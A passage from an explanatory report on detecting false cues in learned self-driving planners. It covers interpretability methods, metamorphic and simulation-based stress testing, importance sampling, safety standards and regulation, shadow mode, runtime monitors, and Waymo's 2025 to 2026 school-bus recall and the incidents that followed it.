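A more serious problem is that CADET can flag a real hazard when detection confidence is low, although Guo and colleagues state that the 0.6 cut-off guarantees it never flags a physically plausible object. Their formula multiplies relevance by confidence. Suppose the detector reports a person directly in the car's path with a confidence of only 0.3, perhaps because it is dark. With a type weight of 1, the person's relevance is 0.3. If this person has the greatest influence in the frame, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7,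 and CADET flags them. An engineer could correct that mistake in a diagnostic report, but if a moving car ignored flagged objects, its planner would lose the only input that would make it brake.

### Concepts inside a planner

CADET removes whole objects and does not examine what the planner has learned about them. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, looked for that information in the planner's internal numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because a network stores many features in overlapping combinations. They therefore trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds the internal numbers x from a set of units z, most of which are zero at any moment:

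x ≈ D z, with D and z chosen to minimise ‖x − D z‖²

Each column of D is a direction in the planner's internal numbers, and a unit's value measures how strongly that direction is present. If the method works, each unit corresponds to one concept. The method was applied mainly to GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths and chooses the best. The selected version had 256 units, of which at most 64 could be active at once, and reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the internal numbers.

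To name the units, the researchers looked at the scenes that activated each one most strongly, grouped units that were active together, and produced a heat map for each. One unit responded to yellow road markings at left turns, and several responded to a car ahead. The researchers warn that many units have no clear meaning and that the heat maps can mislead, for example when a unit responds to lighting or weather rather than an object.

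Next, the researchers linked the units to the planner's choice of path. GTRS gives every candidate path separate scores for progress, collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other requirements. They replaced one unit's value with its average and measured how much each score changed. Units for a car ahead strongly affected the collision scores of paths that would have hit it, as they should. They also affected the traffic-light score, although a car ahead does not determine whether the light is red.

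Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a close car in front often means there is a junction or a red light ahead. A planner with this dependence might be less cautious at a red light when no car is waiting. They did not test such scenes, and the traffic-light score may also use the light itself, so they have identified a possible false cue but have not demonstrated a failure.

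In another planner, iPad, removing the rear camera left every unit unchanged, so the planner was not using that input. Such a planner cannot use the rear camera to account for a lorry close behind when it brakes hard.

### Switching off three units

The researchers then set three units of GTRS permanently to zero. One unit lowered several of the scores, and the other two tended to be active at the same time as it. The table gives the results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on real recordings, with higher scores being better.

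| Measure | All units active | Three units set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Adding the autoencoder had itself reduced the overall score, from 0.524 to 0.496, so the gain over the original planner was 0.069.

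This shows that developers can change a planner's driving through its internal units without retraining it. It is much weaker evidence that the change removed a false dependency. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three units for their effect on the scores, not because they had recognised a false cue in them. The altered planner also made less progress, and a more cautious planner would hit fewer things even if it still relied on the same cues.

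*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the internal features of a single-camera planner depend on what the camera sees. The experiment combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from route and past motion without the image. This result points to past motion as an input that deserves closer testing, which a heat map of the camera image could not have shown. It is not a measure of error, because the share depends on how different the chosen histories were and any planner needs to know its speed.

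Gagvani and colleagues also found that changing single features changed steering and braking in predictable ways. Unlike decoding the hazard from Alpamayo-1.5, such interventions can show whether a planner uses a feature.

### Choosing a method

The methods need different kinds of access and find different faults.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
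| Heat maps | Images that contain the cue, and someone who suspects it | Image regions that affect the output | Blur, lighting and cues nobody suspects |
| CADET | A list of perceived objects and a reliable detector | Objects with more influence than geometry justifies | Undetected objects, buildings and the car's own speed |
| Concept extraction | Access to internal numbers, many scenes and people to name the units | Unexpected links between concepts and scores, and unused inputs | Rare concepts and units without a clear meaning |

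CADET is the easiest to apply repeatedly, since the audit of 81 frames took minutes on one graphics card and needed no labels. Concept extraction takes more work but can reveal a dependence on speed, because the car's own motion also activates units. A heat map might be the best choice for the façade if an engineer already suspected the building and had images of it.

Emergencies are difficult for concept extraction, as they are for planners, because they are rare. A sparse autoencoder minimises its average error over all scenes, so a concept that appears in one frame in 60,000 has almost no effect on its training and may never get a unit. Even if it does, researchers may discard the unit. Gagvani and colleagues, for example, removed rarely active features before grouping the rest.

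## Testing with altered and simulated scenes

Inspecting a planner requires access to its internal numbers or its list of perceived objects, which an outside tester may not have. A *closed-box test* needs only the system's inputs and outputs. The tester changes a scene and observes what the car does. This measures the car's driving directly, but the result depends on which changes the tester makes and how closely the altered scene resembles a real one.

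### Relations between two runs

To judge a driving model on a new image, a tester would normally need to know the correct steering angle for that image, and nobody has recorded one. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by checking how the outputs for two related inputs compare. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form. For a program p, an input i, a change f to the input and a change g to the output,

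p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

If a program calculates sines, reversing the sign of the input should reverse the sign of the output, because sin(−x) = −sin(x). A tester can use this rule to find errors without knowing the sine of any number. For a steering model, a tester might add rain to an image and check that the steering angle stays the same.

Other relations require the output to change. If the tester puts an obstacle in the lane, the planned speed must fall. Testers need both kinds of relation, because a planner that ignored its cameras and copied its past motion would pass every rain test. Roelofs and colleagues deleted irrelevant road users to test a relation that requires the output to stay the same. The matched obstacle scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 tested one that requires it to change.

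Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition to predict steering from camera images. They rotated, blurred and brightened recorded images, and added fog and rain with photo-editing software. They also favoured combinations of changes that activated new units inside the networks, so this was not purely a closed-box test. The relation they checked was

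(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ is the human driver's steering angle for the original image, θ′ is the network's angle for the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ sets the tolerance. With λ at 5, one of the networks could be wrong by almost 14 degrees before the test flagged it.

At that tolerance, the test flagged 6,339 cases, and the team judged 130 of them to be false alarms. Fog accounted for 4,448 cases, 4,112 of them from a single network, and rain accounted for 741. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance, so they are not failure rates. As λ rose from 1 to 10, the number of cases in rain fell from 6,133 to 63.

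These violations could have causes other than reliance on a false cue. Fog hides part of the road, and the networks may have seen too few foggy images in training. When Tian and colleagues retrained one network with foggy and rainy images, its error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10. This drop is consistent with a shortage of training examples, although the test images contained the same artificial fog as the new training images.

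Metamorphic testing also works on lidar. Testers altered the lidar readings sent to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and compared its detections with those from the original readings. They found previously unknown errors in how it detected obstacles.

*AutoMT* (2025) uses a group of language-model agents to automate metamorphic testing. Automation can produce more tests, but a test is useful only if its relation is sound. For example, "rain should not change the speed" would be a bad relation, because careful drivers slow down in rain.

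### Matched routes

The steering tests used separate images, so a network's errors never moved the car. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven recent planners on matched scenes in closed loop. Earlier tests in the CARLA simulator often reused scenarios from the training data, so a planner could succeed by memorising them, and the benchmark addresses this weakness.

The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes, which average 219 metres in length. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same location, traffic and destination, but the researchers changed one aspect of the scenario. There are 17 kinds of changed scenario, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian, or roadworks without the usual warning sign. For a score M, *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, gives the relative change as

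100 × (M on changed routes − M on standard routes) / M on standard routes

The table gives the success rates, averaged over three runs of the benchmark.

| Planner | Main input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| ORION | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
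| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The average relative fall for the seven learned planners was 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. The rule-based driver's results confirm that a car can complete nearly all the changed routes, but comparing it with the learned planners is unfair because the researchers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

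Gerstenecker and colleagues also measured how much each kind of change lowered the scores of the four strongest learned planners, using a score out of 100 that combines success with driving quality. The score fell by 53.6% when the car had to do something that CARLA's training scenarios rarely show, such as wait at a completely blocked road. It fell by 33.6% when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 7.2% when it had to slow or stop for an unfamiliar road user or an altered sign. Harmless objects beside the road made little difference. The planners had therefore learned something about braking that also applied to objects they had not trained on, which is encouraging for emergencies.

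All four planners' scores fell from about 100 to zero when there was a wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall carried a life-size photograph of a road, which might fool a camera. But TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of the picture on it.

PlanT 2.0 provides the clearest evidence of a shortcut. It receives the exact position of every object, so poor perception cannot explain its mistakes. At roadworks, its score fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. When they put a single mailbox on the centre line, where a cone might stand, PlanT swerved as if passing roadworks. Its avoidance thus depended on the cones rather than on whether the lane was blocked. TransFuser++ relied instead on the warning sign, and its score fell from 33 to zero when the sign was missing.

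In the standard version of another scenario, an emergency vehicle crosses in front of the self-driving car even though it doesn't have right of way. SimLingo and PlanT collided more often when an ordinary car crossed instead. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles ignore right of way.

Other failures have different explanations. A planner that drives into a completely blocked road may have had too few examples of stopping and waiting. SimLingo's violations at stop signs rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when the signs had snow, stickers or other alterations. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalised. The results for individual scenarios also rest on few runs, because the 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of change. Each kind has about six pairs, or 18 runs per planner on the changed routes.

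### Searching for the likeliest collision

Matched routes test only the changes that a researcher has chosen. In *adaptive stress testing*, a search program controls the surroundings and looks for the most likely way to make the car crash. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, demonstrated it on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 40 km/h. At each step, the program chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how much error to add to the car's measurements of them. It then received a penalty:

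- −log(1 + M) for each step before a collision, where M measures how unusual the program's choices were
- −10,000 if the run ended without a collision, and a further −1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian

The program therefore did best by causing a collision with the least unusual behaviour it could find.

Koren and colleagues compared two search methods, deep reinforcement learning and the older Monte Carlo tree search. Reinforcement learning took 0.8 million to 1 million simulator steps in each of three scenarios. Tree search took 491 million, 1.85 million and 1.61 billion, or from about two to 1,600 times as many. They did not measure how many steps plain random sampling would have taken.

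In one scenario, the search exposed a fault in the car's software, which ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road and so reacted too late to a person who walked steadily off the kerb. The researchers had programmed this rule themselves, but the search program found the resulting collision without any information about it. A search could in principle expose a learned shortcut in the same way, provided it can vary the cue that the shortcut relies on.

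In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame, so the collisions gave the developers no guidance. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find unavoidable crashes and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a larger and more varied set of failures.

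### Estimating how often a failure occurs

Knowing the likeliest collision does not tell developers how often the car will crash. The direct way to find out is to draw scenes at random from a model of ordinary traffic, simulate them and count the failures. If the true failure rate is r, the typical relative error after N runs is √((1 − r)/(Nr)). For small r, the number of runs needed for a relative error ε is therefore

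N ≈ 1 / (r × ε²)

If a system fails in 1 of every 100,000 runs, estimating that rate with an error of 10% requires 10 million runs. These would produce about 100 failures, and a count of that size typically varies by about 10.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making dangerous scenes more common in the test and then correcting for this. The estimate is

r̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

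Each xᵢ is one simulated scene, including the starting positions and the behaviour of the other road users. F is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. A scene has probability p(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the test, and the ratio p/q gives less weight to failures in scenes that the test has made more common.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one ordinary run in 10,000, and the tested car fails in a tenth of those runs and in no others. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. If the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs, one run in 20 ends in failure. Weighting each failure by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 gives the correct rate, 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001. About 1,900 runs are enough for a 10% error, instead of 10 million.

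This saving is unusually large because the tester knew exactly where the failures were. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, had to search for a good q. They simulated a batch of scenes, picked out the most dangerous, made similar scenes more likely and repeated the process. They tested on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Californian highway, where a model trained on traffic recordings drove five other cars.

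The sampling distribution found by the search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. This comparison does not count the search itself, which took 500,000 runs in the larger experiment. In the scenes drawn from this distribution, traffic tended to box in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. The safety measure also affected what the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated time to collision from the centre of the tested car, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than front or rear collisions.

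Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved a much larger saving. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and which one. This is difficult because dangerous moments are rare, the same problem that Liu and Feng describe for training planners. Their method removes the uneventful moments from the training data, which were 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and joins up the critical ones.

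In the basic test by Feng and colleagues, a car drove 400 metres along a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 310 in trained traffic. After weighting, both tests gave the same crash rate. Testing in ordinary traffic took 190 million runs to reach the chosen precision, while testing in trained traffic took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, they report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The trained traffic also worked on a second driving model without further training, and testing was about 1,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic. Developers might therefore be able to reuse the trained traffic after a software update, whereas a mileage test would have to start again.

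| Method | Compared with | Measured gain | What the search varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing with reinforcement learning | Tree search | 2 to 1,600 times fewer simulator steps | Pedestrians' movements and sensor errors |
| Rare-event simulation | Plain sampling | 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events | Positions, speeds and driving style of other cars |
| Dense reinforcement learning, basic highway test | Plain sampling | 2,100 times fewer runs | Manoeuvres of nearby cars |

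An estimate from importance sampling is only as accurate as its traffic model. If hard braking in the earlier example were twice as common as under p, the car would fail twice as often as estimated. The test distribution q must also cover every kind of scene in which the car can fail, because the estimate omits failures in scenes that never appear in the test. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that a search can still find dangerous scenes when p is wrong.

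None of the three searches varied how objects or buildings looked, so they could expose a planner that reacts too late when another car cuts in, but not one that brakes for a building façade.

### Reconstructed and generated scenes

CARLA's images look artificial, so researchers have begun to build test scenes from real recordings. Cercola and colleagues, for example, tested Alpamayo-1.5 in reconstructed drives. Another approach uses video-generation models, for example to make a simulator's plain images look like camera footage. Gerstenecker and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer as progress in this direction. They also say existing reconstruction-based tests contain too few unusual scenes and do not isolate what caused a failure.

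Scenes that look realistic can produce misleading test results. The depth network MonoDepth failed to detect a fridge on the road until researchers painted a shadow under it. If a reconstruction added a stopped car without its shadow, such a network might miss the car even though it would detect a real one. An unrealistic scene could also hide a fault. The braking systems that failed to stop for mannequins in reflective strips might pass in a simulator that does not reproduce headlight glare.

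There is little evidence on whether failures in simulation recur on real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer, but they argue that a planner must be robust in the CARLA simulator to be robust on the road, though this is not enough. That seems reasonable for planners trained in CARLA, like those they tested. A planner trained on real images, however, could fail in CARLA just because the graphics are unfamiliar. Results can also change from one simulated setting to another. The hazard estimates that Cercola and colleagues fitted in CARLA no longer distinguished hazards in reconstructed drives.

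The particular shortcuts may not transfer either. PlanT could rely on cones because CARLA's roadworks all look much alike, whereas a fleet on real roads would record many different layouts. Planners trained on repetitive scenes may learn whatever is repeated, and this general result is more likely to carry over.

One direct way to check simulation results would be to rebuild some of the scenes on a test track, including both failures and successes, and compare the outcomes. Feng and colleagues did part of this by driving a real car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. Because the other vehicles were simulated, the test does not show whether the car's cameras would have recognised real vehicles in the same positions.

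### Combining the methods

These tests can reveal a false cue only if a person or a search program varies it and the simulator reproduces it. O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that any single method could certify a driving system, and they regard the existing methods as complementary.

If a heat map or another inspection method suggests that the planner is using the façade beside the crossing, an engineer could test this in a reconstruction of the street with four matched scenes, with and without the façade and with and without a person in the road. A planner that responds only to the façade would slow in both scenes that contain it, while one that responds only to the person would slow in both scenes with a person. If the planner uses both, the size of each change in speed would show how much each one matters.

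If the planner relies on the façade, engineers could remove the building from the simulated scene and search for the most likely collision by varying the person's timing, the car's speed and the light. They could use importance sampling to estimate how often such collisions would occur, based on the fleet's records of how often people cross where there is no such façade. They could also repeat the most serious cases on a test track with a mannequin, to check that the simulator is not causing the failures.

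This sequence starts from a cue that testers already suspect. To find cues that nobody suspects, testers could also change the buildings, signs and road markings at random in every simulated run, and check whether the planner's braking changes when the hazard stays the same. That would extend the search to the scene's appearance, but only within the range of buildings and signs available in the simulator.

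## Deciding whether a system is safe to release

A planner can pass every simulated test and still depend on a cue that no tester varied. To decide whether to put it on the road, its developer must judge how much harm the remaining faults could do. Many developers set out this judgement in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

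### How a known bias enters the argument

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can support. For the planner that slows for a façade, the broad claim might be that the car brakes for people at crossings. A narrower claim might be that it brakes equally hard whether or not the building is in view, which the developer could test with matched scenes. If a reviewer objected that the scenes covered only one building, the developer would have to test more buildings or narrow the claim.

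Finding a bias does not automatically rule out a release. The developer can estimate the harm it would cause:

injuries per km = hazards per km × P(failure | hazard) × P(injury | failure)

Suppose the car meets the hazard that exposes the bias once every 10 million km, fails half the time, and injures someone in half of those failures. That makes one injury per 40 million km, or four to five a year for a fleet that drives 180 million km a year. The developer could retrain the planner, keep the car away from such places, add a safeguard, or argue that the risk is acceptable. For a bias that nobody has found, the rates of exposure, failure and injury are all unknown.

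### Three standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when no part of a system has broken but its design cannot handle the situation. A learned shortcut can cause this kind of harm. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the *residual risk*, the risk that remains, meets criteria they have set and justified. When an engineer discovers the façade rule, it becomes a known hazard. A long test drive without a failure helps less, because it provides little evidence about any single rare hazard.

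Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers derive requirements for training data from what the system must do safely, and analyse how gaps or errors in the data could lead to a hazard. To protect against shortcuts, the requirements have to cover combinations of objects and settings, because a dataset could contain the required number of pedestrians but show nearly all of them beside the same building.

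UL 4600, first published in 2020 and originally drafted by a team that Koopman led, lists topics a safety case must address, including the quality of the training data, and requires an independent assessment. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show after release if a claim in the case is false. For the façade, one indicator could be how often the car brakes with nothing in its path. The standard sets no maximum crash rate.

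None of the three standards prescribes a particular counterfactual test for false cues, so a developer could follow all three carefully and still miss a false cue.

### Rules in force in late 2026

UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Authorities in countries that use it audit the manufacturer's safety management and check the manufacturer's evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, was due for a vote in June 2026. Governments have six months to object to a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before about the end of 2026.

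In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that they have dealt with the hazards in scenarios the vehicle could reasonably meet, and to report safety problems after release. The AI Act sets detailed requirements for training data. These do not apply directly to road vehicles, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes vehicle rules.

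In the United States, the federal regulator NHTSA does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. States can restrict driverless cars, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023.

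Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, but the government planned to start the full authorisation scheme only in the second half of 2027. China admits automated cars through a pilot scheme that four ministries announced in 2023. Manufacturers must pass safety assessments that cover the kind of design weakness addressed by ISO 21448. A mandatory Chinese safety standard for automated driving had not yet taken effect.

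These rules require evidence about hazards and risk in general, but none sets a test for whether a model relies on a false cue.

### Driving silently beside a human

In *silent running*, which many developers call shadow mode, a new planner runs in a car that a person is driving. It receives live sensor data and plans a path, but its commands do not reach the brakes or the steering, so the developer can test it on real roads and in real weather without putting anyone at risk. The developer records the moments when the plan differs from what the driver does, such as when the planner would have stopped for a façade on an empty street but the driver carried on.

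Silent running is still an open-loop test. Let s be the present situation, a the action taken, and u everything else that affects what happens next, such as how a cyclist reacts. The next situation is then

s′ = f(s, a, u)

A release decision depends on the result of the planner's action, but the log records f(s, a, u) only for the action the driver took.

Suppose a person steps into the road and the driver brakes just in time. If the planner would have braked a second later and hit the person, the log still shows a safe stop. An engineer could infer the collision from the delay between the two brake commands. But a planner that copies the car's past motion calls for braking one frame after the driver does, so there is almost no delay, even though the planner would not have braked on its own.

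A simulator can continue the scene from the moment the planner and driver disagreed, but it has to assume how other people would have reacted. The same problem arises after a real collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its car slowed from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 23 km/h. The figure for the human driver comes from Waymo's model, since nobody could observe a human in the same situation.

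### Staged release and runtime monitors

In a *staged release*, the planner controls the car, at first in a few vehicles or under a safety operator's supervision, and later in more vehicles and places. This provides closed-loop evidence while limiting how many people a fault can affect. But early stages contain few emergencies, and when an operator brakes in time, the developer can't see what the planner would have done next.

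A *runtime monitor* checks the system while it drives. It might compare the planned path with obstacles that a separate sensor has detected, or check whether the scene resembles the training data. If the check fails, the car can slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

A monitor helps less if it fails in the same situations as the planner. Suppose the planner fails in one hazard in 1,000 and the monitor misses one of those failures in 100. If their errors are unrelated, one hazard in 100,000 gets past both. But if both learned from the same recordings that a dark shadow marks the bottom of an obstacle, both may overlook a fallen load without one. If the monitor misses half of the planner's failures, one hazard in 2,000 gets past both.

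A monitor also needs time to act and must not brake without cause. The stopping correction for Alpamayo-1.5 had difficulty with this once it had to estimate where obstacles were.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

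Bus cameras in Austin recorded 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The Atlanta school district reported six between May and 11 November.

Waymo explained the behaviour in a recall filing dated 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that change, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and so make the car drive on. Earlier releases had the feature without this effect, so testing them could not have revealed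 the fault.

The filing does not establish a learned bias. Waymo did not say whether the new prediction method was a trained model or mention any fault in training data, and the form's field for the cause is blank. Engineers may have written a rule that gave priority to clearing the way. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, the published account describes the wrong behaviour more fully than its cause.

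Waymo's engineers developed a repair in October. After what the filing calls "successful validation", which Waymo did not describe, the company installed the repair in stages between 5 and 17 November on all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

A staged rollout could have shown little in those twelve days. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If a tenth of the fleet had received an update that changed nothing, those cars would still have had an 84% chance of going a week without a citation.

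The stated cause also may not explain every incident. If the first Atlanta case happened in May, as the district's count implies, software released in August cannot have caused it.

### Incidents after the repair

The violations continued. The school district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that on 1 December a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for almost a minute. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Blad reports that Atlanta had counted nine by late January.

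The Austin district recorded 19 violations in about 12 weeks before the repair was complete and five in roughly five and a half school weeks afterwards, so the update did not end the behaviour. It may have reduced the rate, since the earlier rate would have produced about eight violations in the later period. But even at that rate, chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in six, so these counts cannot establish whether the rate fell.

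At least one later incident happened differently from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

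In this case, the software was uncertain enough to request human input, and a person gave it false information. Uncertainty about the signals would be a separate problem from the mistaken priority in the recall. Waymo may already have suspected such a problem. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in December the company collected data on the district's buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognised and responded to the signals. A repair can work as intended and still leave other causes of the same violation.

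The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its inquiry (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026).

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall's repair was adequate. It said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair on 17 November 2025. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that opening a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

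The incident rate may have fallen after the software repair, even though most of the incidents in NHTSA's count came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and about nine school months followed it. If the fleet had stayed the same size and the records were complete for both periods, most incidents would have come after the repair even if it had cut the rate by three quarters. But the early tallies from Austin and Atlanta contain about 25 incidents before the repair and only about eight after it. NHTSA's count must therefore include many incidents missing from those tallies, which either happened later or reached the agency in some other way.

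Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is evidence of improvement, but citations do not capture every violation, because a camera or a police officer usually has to record the car. Waymo stated in its recall filing that the first known incident, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

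If Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped school buses a week, about 20 school weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in 6,700. Waymo has said its cars encounter thousands a week. But the calculation only works if every encounter is recorded, not just those that led to a citation, and the software doesn't change during that time. A stronger test of whether the fault has been fixed would replay the recorded incidents, vary the position of the bus and the surrounding traffic, and check that the car stays stopped until the bus's signals end.

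In December 2025 Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers pass stopped school buses illegally an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, so the claim may well be true. But the comparison doesn't show whether the update fixed the fault, because a car could outperform the average driver and still have it.

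The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, and the company refused. Suspending service at those times would have kept the cars away from most loading buses, even if Waymo had not found every cause of the violations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down or continue when its cars have demonstrably broken the law. Waymo did restrict freeway driving in 2026 over a fault in construction zones, until engineers could find and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to a recall filing published by NHTSA (2026).
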